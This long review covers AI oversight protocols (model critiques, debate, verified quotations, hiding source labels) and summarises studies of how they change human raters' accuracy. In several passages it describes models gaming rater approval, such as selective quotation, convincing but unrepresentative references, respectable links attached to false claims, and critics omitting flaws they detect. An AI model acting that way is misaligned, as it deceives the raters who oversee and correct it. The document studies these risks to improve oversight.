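Simple arithmetic shows what this argument needs. Suppose a critic points out a real flaw in a share *h* of wrong answers and invents a flaw in a share *m* of correct ones. A rater who was about to accept the answer changes their mind with probability *p* if the flaw is real and *q* if it is invented. If critiques never turn a rejection into an acceptance, the new rates are

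*f*′ = *f*(1 − *hp*) and *a*′ = *a*(1 − *mq*).

Under Protocol A in the earlier example, raters start with *a* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.60. A critic might find flaws in half of the wrong answers and invent them in 30% of the correct ones. If raters believe 70% of the real flaws and 30% of the invented ones, *f* falls to 0.39 and *a* to 0.82, so discrimination rises from 0.30 to 0.43. If they believe 70% of the invented flaws too, *a* falls to 0.71 and discrimination is only 0.32. A critic that attacked correct answers as often and as convincingly as wrong ones would reduce discrimination.

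The critic has to find real flaws, which is harder when a model can recognise a bad answer but can't explain what is wrong with it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of asking which word is most likely to come next in a document. A model may pick the right word from many small statistical cues that it can't explain, and debate would then reward a less accurate answer that is easier to defend.

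The rater must also be able to check the critic's claim. Checking a factorization by multiplying the factors is easy, but an objection to one step of a long legal argument may take as long to assess as the argument itself. In an extreme version of this, called the obfuscated arguments problem, a debater presents a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate, so the honest side knows the conclusion is wrong but can't show the judge the error. Recchia and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how serious the problem is.

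Finally, false critiques have to be less convincing than true ones. If a critic attacks the correct claim that 3,121 is prime by saying that 43 divides it, the rater can refute this with one division. If the critic instead objects that the proof never tested any number above the square root, the rater has to know why those tests are unnecessary. Vague or technical objections are harder to dismiss, so *q* depends partly on how specific the protocol requires critiques to be.

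Counting correct verdicts can hide a failure of this last condition. Recchia and colleagues point out that most studies don't record whether judges who reject a flawed answer have found its actual flaw. If a rater rejects a wrong answer because they believe an invented flaw, the verdict is scored as correct, but the same credulity would lead them to reject correct answers.

### Early tests of model-written critiques

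Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise summaries of one aspect of a passage. They asked raters to write as many different critiques of each summary as they could. Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, ranked by the model's own estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt any of them with a click.

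In some of the summaries, a human writer had planted a flaw and tried to make it hard to detect. Raters found 27% of these flaws alone and 45% with the model's critiques. The writers who planted the flaws judged 73% of the critiques that raters wrote alone to be valid, and 71% of those written with help, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest. Raters took hardly any longer with help, even though they wrote more.

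The critiques also made raters harsher. On summaries written by the model, raters found something to criticise 54% of the time without help and 78% of the time with it, and their average score fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional critiques were about minor flaws, often omissions. The lower scores may have been more accurate, but the study had no correct scores to compare them with, so it can't show whether raters got better at telling good summaries from bad ones. Saunders and colleagues had first asked raters to compare answers, which is closer to how developers collect preferences, but found that task more difficult to work with.

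They also tested whether models could explain the flaws they detected. Larger models wrote better critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise. But their ability to write critiques showed no clear sign of catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones. A model may therefore detect a flaw but leave it out of the critique that the rater sees.

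Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code from OpenAI's own training data. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by a model and describe each bug. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered program, and the researchers used these ratings to train a critic called CriticGPT. Critiques were easier to judge when the contractors knew where the bug was. The contractors agreed less with each other about critiques of unaltered code.

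CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although they had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But CriticGPT also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did.

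CriticGPT generated many candidate critiques, scored each by adding a bonus for every passage of code it commented on to a quality score, and selected the one with the highest total. With a larger bonus, the selected critiques were longer and missed fewer real problems but contained more false ones, so *h* and *m* both rose. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which bonus would be best for training, because finding out would require a separate set of ratings for each.

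Combining people with the critic was more successful. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft could delete, edit or add comments, and often deleted some. These teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, though still more than people working without the critic.

A further test used answers that one rater had already called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of cases, the second rater agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down to a similar degree only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% comes only from answers it had flagged, and the raters had just read an argument against those answers.

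Neither study reports how often raters accepted correct and wrong answers. McAleese and colleagues assume that helping raters catch more bugs will lead to better models, but they acknowledge that critics could introduce consistent biases into the ratings.

### Newer evidence on critiques

Developers can also use critics to choose which items a person should check. *ACT as Human* (2025) used models to look for errors in the labels of existing datasets, and false alarms amounted to roughly 5–15% of each dataset. On about 50,000 images, GPT-4o raised 2,805 false alarms, compared with 4,866 for picking images at random. A false alarm in this setup mainly wastes a check. If the person doing the check also sees the critique, it can lead them to reject a correct label.

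Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct recent test with human raters, in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. (This is a different group from the Wen and colleagues who studied misleading answers.) They gave 32 university graduates mathematics and English questions from Chinese exams that were too hard for most of them. In one condition, participants saw two answers by an AI model, with its reasoning, and then chose their own final answer. In another, they also saw two critiques in which the same model compared those answers and chose an answer of its own. The model was a small or large version of Qwen2.5.

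| Exam and model | Raters who saw answers only | The model's critiques | Raters who saw answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small model | 53.1% | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, large model | 68.8% | 61.7% | 70.3% |
| English, small model | 59.4% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| English, large model | 67.2% | 65.6% | 64.1% |

The table shows how often each reached the correct answer. Critiques improved raters' accuracy in three settings and reduced it in one. The percentages are consistent with 64 verdicts per cell, which would mean that critiques raised the total from 159 correct verdicts out of 256 to 165. That difference could easily be chance. In mathematics with the small model, raters' confidence rose from 2.6 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, though they gave only two more correct answers.

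Wen, Lou and colleagues conclude that critiques of this kind let people oversee models that outperform them. They base this partly on the finding that participants were usually more accurate than the AI output they reviewed. But participants who saw only the answers were already 1.6 to 7.0 points more accurate than those answers, so much of this advantage isn't due to the critiques.

The results were better when people wrote both the answers and the critiques. Adding critiques raised accuracy on all five types of exam question, by 1.6 to 8.1 points. However, critiques had an advantage of at most 4 points over a majority vote among reviewers without critiques, which took a similar amount of total labour, and they had no advantage on one exam.

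### Debates with human judges

After a few small experiments on other tasks, researchers tested debate with human judges on reading comprehension. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues reported that neither single-turn nor two-turn debate helped people answer hard questions (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*; *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*).

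Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy in both *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024). Human judges in the second study reached up to 88% accuracy. But in both experiments the debaters had access to a passage that the judges couldn't read, so much of the benefit may have come from debaters quoting evidence the judges would not otherwise have seen. The advantage of debate shrinks when judges can read the passage too. The results apply best to raters who have no time to read the relevant document.

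In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 participants, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o wrote the arguments, using reference sources. In debates, two opposing sides argued over three rounds, and participants could question either side. In consultancies, a single consultant argued for an assigned position that was right about half the time. Participants gave a verdict before and after each debate or consultancy.

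Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The published figures also include how often judges agreed with correct and wrong positions. In consultancy, accepting a position means agreeing with the consultant. In a debate one side is always right, so *a* is the share of judges who sided with the correct debater and *f* is the share who sided with the wrong one.

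| Protocol | True acceptance, before → after | False acceptance, before → after | Discrimination, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 62% → 84% | 39% → 63% | 0.23 → 0.21 |
| Debate | 63% → 70% | 37% → 30% | 0.26 → 0.40 |

The consultants were very persuasive, but overall they did not help participants tell correct positions from wrong ones. They raised acceptance of correct positions by 22 points and of wrong ones by slightly more. Participants who started with the right verdict and then heard a consultant argue against it ended up wrong half the time. Debate improved both rates.

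Debate's advantage over consultancy differed between groups, however. Participants with mainstream views gained 6.9 points from debate and lost 7.5 from consultancy. Sceptical participants gained from both, and their final accuracy was only 4.7 points higher with debate, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.2). Much of the overall gap therefore comes from consultancy making mainstream participants less accurate.

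Participants remained overconfident after debates. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Participants scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said they were 50% sure would score 0.25, so participants did only slightly better than that after debate and clearly worse after consultancy.

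The study didn't include a group that read a neutral summary of the same sources. Some of the gain from debate may have come from the information in the arguments, and a summary might have provided it with less work.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports a smaller result in the same direction. On questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, had a p-value of 1.0 and so is no evidence of an effect. Weaker model judges didn't improve through debate, which is a reason for caution about using model judges to predict how people will respond.

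### When a critic helps a judge

Still, experiments with model judges can compare many versions of a protocol at low cost, and one suggests why critiques help in some studies and not in others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution to a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles about abstract patterns. Nothing was hidden from the judge, and the baseline was open consultancy.

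Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to verdicts of "correct" and "incorrect", so a judge can score lower merely for accepting most answers, but the error rates show a real improvement. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges endorsed 7 to 10 fewer of every 100 wrong solutions than under consultancy and rejected correct ones about as often.

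According to Elasky and colleagues, the successful pairings differed from the others in that the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the successful pairings, judges did their own checking in 78–100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In one unsuccessful pairing, that share fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, so the critic's objection seems to have replaced the judge's own checking.

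Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so we can't tell from the experiment whether one alone would be enough. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis supported by five cases.

The exam results from Wen, Lou and colleagues fit the first condition surprisingly well. The model's critiques were more accurate than unaided raters in only one of the four settings, English with the small model, and showing critiques helped most there, by almost 8 points. In the other three, the critiques were less accurate than the raters, and the effect ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 3. The hypothesis predicts this pattern for people, but with so few verdicts it could be a coincidence.

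Before adopting a critic, a developer could test both conditions by giving raters and the critic the same answers, whose correctness is already known. If the critic does no better than the raters, its critiques would add little. The developer could also record whether raters run the counterexample or look up the quoted line before giving a verdict.

Elasky and colleagues also found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When they removed the later rebuttals, judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. Giving the judge a second consultant didn't help as much as adding a critic, at least on the programming tasks. So for model judges, an answer followed by one independent critique works about as well as a full debate and uses less compute.

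### What critiques and debates cost

Full debates are slow. Sessions in the study by Rahman and colleagues averaged about 11 minutes, so a rater could judge five or six true-or-false claims an hour. Critiques add much less reading. Saunders and colleagues saw little change in the time raters took, and in the study by Wen, Lou and colleagues the time per question sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Stopping a debate after the first critique would save most of its time, but the evidence that this may be enough comes from model judges. Rahman and colleagues tested only three-round debates, so their results don't show whether people need the later rounds.

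Plausible objections also lead raters to reject correct answers. After debates, participants rejected 30 of every 100 correct positions, compared with 16 after consultancies. But they accepted only 30 wrong positions instead of 63, which makes debate the better choice for most purposes. Elasky and colleagues found no increase in rejected correct answers with their critics, which mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions and seldom invented objections. A critic that lists many complaints, like CriticGPT with a large bonus for length, could have a very different effect. A model trained on the resulting verdicts might also learn to avoid true statements that are easy to attack.

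A debate can also create a false balance, because both sides get equal space however strong the evidence is for one of them. Most raters would accept a plainly right answer without a debate, so an opposing case can do little except raise doubts. The experiments give little evidence of how often this happens, because Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose claims whose false versions were plausible. Even so, among participants who were initially right and strongly confident, 13% switched to the wrong verdict after a debate.

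One remedy is to let the critic agree, as Elasky and colleagues did. Saunders and colleagues required their model to critique even perfect answers, but it could also estimate whether an answer had any flaws. A developer could use that estimate to decide whether to request a critique. Raters would then see opposing arguments only when the critic finds a flaw, which would also save time. But if the critic misses an error, the rater would get no warning and might take the lack of a critique as a sign that the answer is correct.

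## Requiring evidence the rater can check

Explanations and critiques help raters most when they point to something the rater can check. A protocol can require this by making the model support its claims with passages from a source. The rater then decides whether a short passage supports a claim, which is usually easier than deciding whether the claim is true. But an answer can be wrong even when the passages offered for it are convincing.

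### Citations, quotations and support

A citation names a source, such as a web page or an article, where the rater can look for the claim. The source may not contain the claim, though, and language models sometimes cite sources that don't exist. A verified quotation is a passage that software has matched against the source. A supporting quotation gives the reader good reason to believe the claim. Software can easily confirm that a source exists and contains the quoted words, but a rater or a model judge has to decide whether those words support the claim.

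Suppose an answer claims that a windmill can never produce as much energy as it took to build. It cites a real source and accurately quotes it as saying that windmills "may never generate enough energy payback". The original sentence is about poorly placed windmills, and it continues that "a good wind site could generate it in three years or less". The citation is real and the quotation would pass a software check, but the source contradicts the claim. (The claim comes from a meme that misrepresents the original, and Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, used it in a fact-checking experiment.)

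A rater who sees only the quoted words can't see what the answer left out. An irrelevant quotation is easier to catch because the rater can see that it doesn't address the claim. Selective quotation is therefore more likely to work as a way of gaming the rater's approval.

### What WebGPT and GopherCite verified

Two early systems established the basic design. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. When it quoted a passage, software checked that the passage appeared on the current page, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing, and saved it with the page's title and domain name. The model then wrote an answer based on the saved passages, but nothing verified what it wrote.

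Raters compared two answers to the same question, usually a question from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy each answer's sources were, marked how well the references supported each claim, and then said which answer was more useful overall. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues did not require raters to research the facts themselves, judging that this would be difficult and subjective.

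Training used only the final comparison, and for most of the project the steps before it were optional 90% of the time. A rater could therefore skip the claim-by-claim check and favour the answer that looked better referenced, and the reward model would learn from that choice as if the rater had checked.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes GopherCite, which had a stricter format. Each response consisted of an answer, the title of a document and one passage from it. Software restricted the passage to exact text from the retrieved documents, so the model could not misquote them. Without this restriction, the largest model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after its initial training.

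Raters judged whether each response was plausible and whether it was supported before choosing the one they preferred. An answer was plausible if it was a reasonable and relevant reply, and supported if the evidence was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they needed more information or happened to know it was false.

In one case, someone asked GopherCite about the day "the pubs ran dry" in the poem *9–3*. It answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted the lines about the pubs, which contain no date. The answer was correctly rated plausible but unsupported.

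Menick and colleagues also took reference answers from an existing set of questions and paired them with different passages from the relevant Wikipedia article, so only the evidence varied.

| Passage shown with the reference answer | Rated plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| A random sentence | 3.5% |
| The article's first sentence | 19.1% |
| The sentence closest in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
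| A passage chosen by a person | 83.5% |

Ratings ranged from almost total rejection to general approval even though every passage was a genuine quotation from the right article, so a verified quotation guarantees little. Requiring evidence also lowers the true acceptance rate, since raters rejected about one in six reference answers even when a person had picked the passage.

GopherCite's best version scored 80% on the same questions and 67% on a set from "Explain Like I'm Five". It wrote many candidate responses and selected the one that the reward model scored highest. The first response from the model before reinforcement learning scored only 50% and 36%. When the system could say "I don't know" if the reward score was low, it attempted only 70% of the questions and its scores rose to over 90% and over 80%.

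### Supported answers that are false

These scores measure what raters thought of the evidence, which Menick and colleagues found could differ greatly from the truth. They tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported when they saw the evidence. When they instead saw lists of correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22.4% of the same answers truthful. So at least 36.9% of the answers were judged plausible and supported but not truthful.

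GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters' comments suggest they knew such answers weren't literally true, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of the favourable ratings. But a true answer may have no passage to quote, because few people write that energy drinks don't give you wings. In that case, requiring a quotation for every answer favours the false answer.

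Other true claims are hard to support with a short quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Supporting that claim would require listing every president's occupations. Some claims need several passages and an argument connecting them, but GopherCite could provide only one passage.

Both groups also warn about selective evidence. Nakano and colleagues say their procedure encourages models to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if these don't fairly represent the evidence. When WebGPT was asked whether someone who dreams of something and makes a wish will succeed, its answer was that wishes can come true "by the power of thought". Menick and colleagues point out that a single study can seem convincing to someone who doesn't know that others failed to replicate it. Both groups suggest debate, in which another model can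 look for contrary evidence.

GopherCite's reward model received only the quoted passage from a document, to match what raters saw. This makes selective quotation especially hard to penalise. If GopherCite stopped quoting just before an important qualification, the missing words could not affect its reward.

Nakano and colleagues also worried that citations would make answers look more authoritative and so increase overreliance. Neither group compared raters who saw references with raters who didn't, so we can't tell from their results whether the evidence reduced false acceptance.

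### Evidence with and without the AI's conclusions

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared raters with and without evidence, and tested the effect of also showing them an AI's conclusions. They used 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

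A separate AI assistant checked the same sentences. Its output had five parts:

- search results, with links and short extracts
- evidence, a selection of word-for-word quotations from those results
- reasoning, which divided the sentence into claims and assessed each against the evidence
- judgments, the verdicts on each claim and on the whole sentence
- confidence, the share of repeated runs that reached the same overall verdict.

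The assistant was correct on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual raters working without it averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was correct on only 60.5%. People could help most on these sentences, so the researchers concentrated on them.

They divided raters into ten groups averaging about 72 people. One group worked without the assistant, eight saw different selections of its output, and one saw two opposing outputs, as in a single-turn debate. All raters could search the web themselves.

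| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

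The 45% is an estimate from the other numbers in its row. One figure caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the text repeatedly gives 67.3%, which also fits the separate results for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

Search results with evidence were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). Accuracy rose by 8 points when the AI's hidden verdict was right and by 2.5 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may have been sound even where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

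Adding reasoning and judgments made raters much more likely to follow the AI. They gained about 15 points when it was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong, and the loss shows clear overreliance. Showing the overall judgment and confidence without evidence also caused significant overreliance. The judgment alone had a smaller effect that narrowly missed significance.

Which version gives the highest overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If the accuracy rates in the table held elsewhere, raters would be more accurate with evidence alone than with added reasoning and judgments when the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. Above that, the version with judgments would give higher overall accuracy, even though raters would still do much worse on the AI's errors. A developer who tested both on mostly easy sentences could therefore choose the version that misleads raters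 most.

The experiment gives good evidence that showing raters a conclusion can mislead them, but weaker evidence that quotations help. If the comparisons were independent, testing nine forms of assistance would produce at least one result as strong as p = 0.023 by chance about 19% of the time. The evidence version significantly outperformed the two opposing outputs and judgments with confidence, but not the other versions.

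The researchers also repeated three of the conditions, offering to double raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters then reached 68.9% accuracy and raters with evidence 72.4%, a difference that wasn't significant. Raters who saw reasoning and judgments still followed the AI's mistakes.

The poor result for opposing outputs contrasts with the results of the debate experiments in the previous section. Jain and colleagues had not trained their assistant to argue both sides, and raters in this group had twice as much text to read as those in any other. They may have ignored it.

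The study has two limits as evidence about approval gaming. First, Jain and colleagues split their results by whether the AI's verdict was right, not by whether the sentence was accurate, so the true and false acceptance rates are unknown. Second, the assistant was checking sentences it hadn't written, whereas in WebGPT and GopherCite, the model that wrote the answer also chose the evidence for it, and training rewarded evidence that raters found convincing. Quotations selected that way could be much more misleading.

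### When raters gained experience

Jain and colleagues next opened the evidence version to everyone in their rater pool. They used the AI's verdict where it was confident and a majority vote of these raters for the 280 sentences where it was uncertain. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the votes came from unaided raters and 87.7% for the AI alone.

However, the unaided votes came from the first wave of the study, when raters had less practice. In the last wave, practised raters worked with and without the assistant during the same period, and the benefit of evidence disappeared. Unaided raters judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly, close to the earlier 75.1% for raters with evidence. The combined accuracy was 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with evidence. Most of the earlier two-point gain therefore probably came from practice.

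Raters who saw the assistant's full output, including its judgments and confidence, now did significantly worse than unaided raters. Their accuracy on the uncertain sentences was 70.0%, about 4 points lower. Without the confidence score, the difference was no longer significant.

Some of the "unaided" raters in this wave may have learned how to check a sentence from using the assistant earlier. If so, evidence could have had a lasting benefit that the comparison missed. But it's just as possible that the raters only needed practice. Either way, a developer can't assume that what helps new raters will still help a few months later.

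### Sources compared with explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2023), a study of people checking facts, gives some earlier support to the finding that evidence causes less overreliance than conclusions. According to Jain and colleagues, the study found that retrieved passages avoided overreliance. Explanations for and against a claim also reduced it, but they made people less willing to rely on the AI when it was right.

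*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports that people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when it included links to sources, and were more confident in their own answers. But they clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time, so the contents of the sources can't explain much of the benefit.

Kim and colleagues suggest that sources may make people think more carefully, while Warren and colleagues suggest that people may have judged the sources by how credible they looked. Kim and colleagues had chosen sources with correct information, so in their study a credible link was a good sign. A model that selects its own links could exploit the same habit by attaching a respectable source to a false claim. It would need no information about the individual rater, because most people don't click.

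### Whether raters open the evidence

Raters open sources much more often when the protocol puts the text on the page where they are working. Warren and colleagues recruited 208 people online and showed each of them eight claims with an AI's verdict of true or false. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents in boxes on the same page, and they had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research".

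Of these participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Warren and colleagues think this was partly because the documents were easier to reach than an external link. The fact-checking task may also have seemed more serious than ordinary question answering. By contrast, in a study they cite of answers to health questions, people clicked on links only about 7% of the time.

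Explanations made raters less likely to check the evidence. In the group that saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. The explanations often summarised the evidence, so raters may have felt they had already read it. But if a summary is selective, it will mislead the raters who skip the document.

In this experiment, the drop in checking did no measurable harm. Participants used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and the explanations didn't significantly change how often they used its verdicts. Everyone had access to the documents, so the study can't show how much the documents helped. For 27% of the correct verdicts, participants chose to do more research, which isn't the same as rejecting the claim.

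Pilot sessions with only five people in total suggest a way to make raters check more. At first, participants had unlimited time and decided whether each claim was true or false. They often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. Warren and colleagues wanted to study how people use an AI's output, so they changed the question and added the time limit. A developer who wants raters to resist persuasion might prefer the original version.

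Raters who open a document may still judge it poorly. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and participants tried to guess how reliable each one was from its language and format. Many took statistics as a sign of credibility. One participant usually sided with the AI if the evidence contained "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing in the documents identified the sources. A model trained on such ratings could learn to select passages with numbers, whether or not the numbers support its claims.

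### What checking costs

Nakano and colleagues' raters took about ten minutes to compare two answers and their references. At that rate, the project's roughly 21,500 comparisons needed about 3,600 hours of work, most of it by people with university degrees. Despite the detailed procedure, two raters agreed only 73% of the time, counting a neutral rating as half an agreement with any other. Evidence makes the task more definite but still leaves a lot to the rater's judgment.

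Every form of assistance that Jain and colleagues tested increased the time raters spent on each sentence. Raters took longest with search results alone, possibly because they had to find the useful parts themselves, and selected quotations also slowed them considerably. In the first wave, unaided raters completed about 25 ratings per hour. Raters with evidence later completed about 15 per hour, but part of this difference arose because they saw only sentences on which the AI was less confident.

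Showing more of the source would protect raters better against selective quotation, but it would add to this reading time. One compromise is to display the sentences before and after each quotation, with the full document one click away. In the windmill example, the rater would then see the qualification without reading the whole article. The extra sentences would not help if the contrary evidence were on another page, because the rater would have to know that it existed or have someone else look for it.

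## Hiding the source, and comparing answers instead of scoring them

A source's name helps a rater find a quotation, but it can also impress a rater who never checks the quotation. Raters may also judge an answer differently if they believe a doctor or a famous model wrote it.

Developers have to decide whether raters know who or what wrote an answer, and whether they compare two answers or score one at a time. Hiding the source and comparing answers remove different biases, and developers can do either without the other. Chatbot Arena does both by hiding the models' names and asking for comparisons, but a rater can also score a single anonymous answer or compare two labelled ones.

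### The same text under different labels

Researchers measure the effect of a source label by showing people identical texts and changing only the label. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected 16,200 judgments from online crowdworkers. (This is a different group from the Zhu and colleagues who studied justifications.) Each worker chose between a text by a person and a text by an AI model. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped.

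*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used the same three conditions with 556 people, who chose which of two passages better matched a literary style. One passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and the other from GPT-4. The first three rows below come from the crowdworkers and the last from the literary experiment.

| Task | Chose the human text, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
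|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting for readability | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarising news | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive writing | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |
| Matching a literary style | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% |

Without labels, people leaned slightly towards the AI's text in every task. Moving the "human" label from one text to the other changed the result by 32 to 37 points among the crowdworkers and by 14 points in the literary experiment. The literary labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so some of that effect may reflect Queneau's fame. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias in model judges with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they didn't test those labels on people.

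Readability and style are partly matters of taste. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested judgments of reasoning instead. They asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Each person saw either the same label on every comment or no label.

| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
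|---|---|
| Written by human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84, with little difference between labels. The "human" label made fallacious comments more acceptable, which shrank the gap between sound and fallacious comments from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. People who saw either label that put a human first also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less carefully.

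The "AI" label made little difference compared with no label. People in this experiment seem to have given extra credit to humans rather than penalising AI. Raters in training usually know that a model wrote everything they read, so labelling the answers as AI probably matters little. Claims inside the answer may matter more. If a model writes "in my years as a physician", the answer appears to come from a human, and a developer can't hide that claim without editing the answer.

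The effect of a source label varies with the material. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same advice 0.28 standard deviations more reliable when they thought it came from a human rather than an AI, but found it no easier or harder to understand. *Know Your Author* (2026) reports no reliable effect on ratings of short fiction. The surrounding items can matter too. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which an AI label lowered trust in Airbnb profiles only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. A developer who mixes human-written answers into a rating task could create the same conditions.

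The results for model judges conflict. The 13 models that Haverals and Martin tested showed a 34-point bias towards the "human" label, more than twice the bias in people. In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o compared pairs of explanations. It chose the first explanation 62% of the time when the first was labelled "expert" and the second "unknown source", but 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Its written reasons never mentioned the labels, so reading a judge's reasons wouldn't reveal the bias.

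By contrast, the three newer models in the study by Nahar and colleagues rated fallacies about the same under every label. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that model reviewers of research papers didn't significantly penalise disclosed AI assistance, though all of them gave lower ratings when the stated author was an AI. Label effects on models were larger in comparisons than in scores for a single text. The tasks and models also differed, so this is only a hint that comparison makes labels more influential.

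### When raters recognise the author anyway

Removing the name doesn't help if raters can recognise the author's style, but most people can't tell AI text from human text. When Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues asked their crowdworkers which text a person had written, about half got it wrong for rewriting and persuasion, and 43% for summaries. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six other experiments with 4,600 people, whose accuracy was 50–52%, and reports that in a separate study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%.

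*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) collected 1,790 judgments of 300 articles. People who rarely or never used language models were poor at recognising AI text but confident in their verdicts, while five people who often used the models for writing were accurate. Professional raters, who read model answers all day, are probably closer to the second group than to the general public.

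People find it harder to tell one model from another, but the text contains the clues needed to do so. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers on 10,000 texts per model. The classifiers could identify which model had written a new text with high accuracy, and fairly well even among models in the same family. A rater who has read thousands of answers from one company's models might learn to recognize some of the same patterns.

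A model can also give its name. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how researchers linked 64 unreleased models on Chatbot Arena to their developers by asking questions such as "Who are you?" The site discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, but this rule can't exclude votes from people who recognise a favourite model by its headings and opening phrases.

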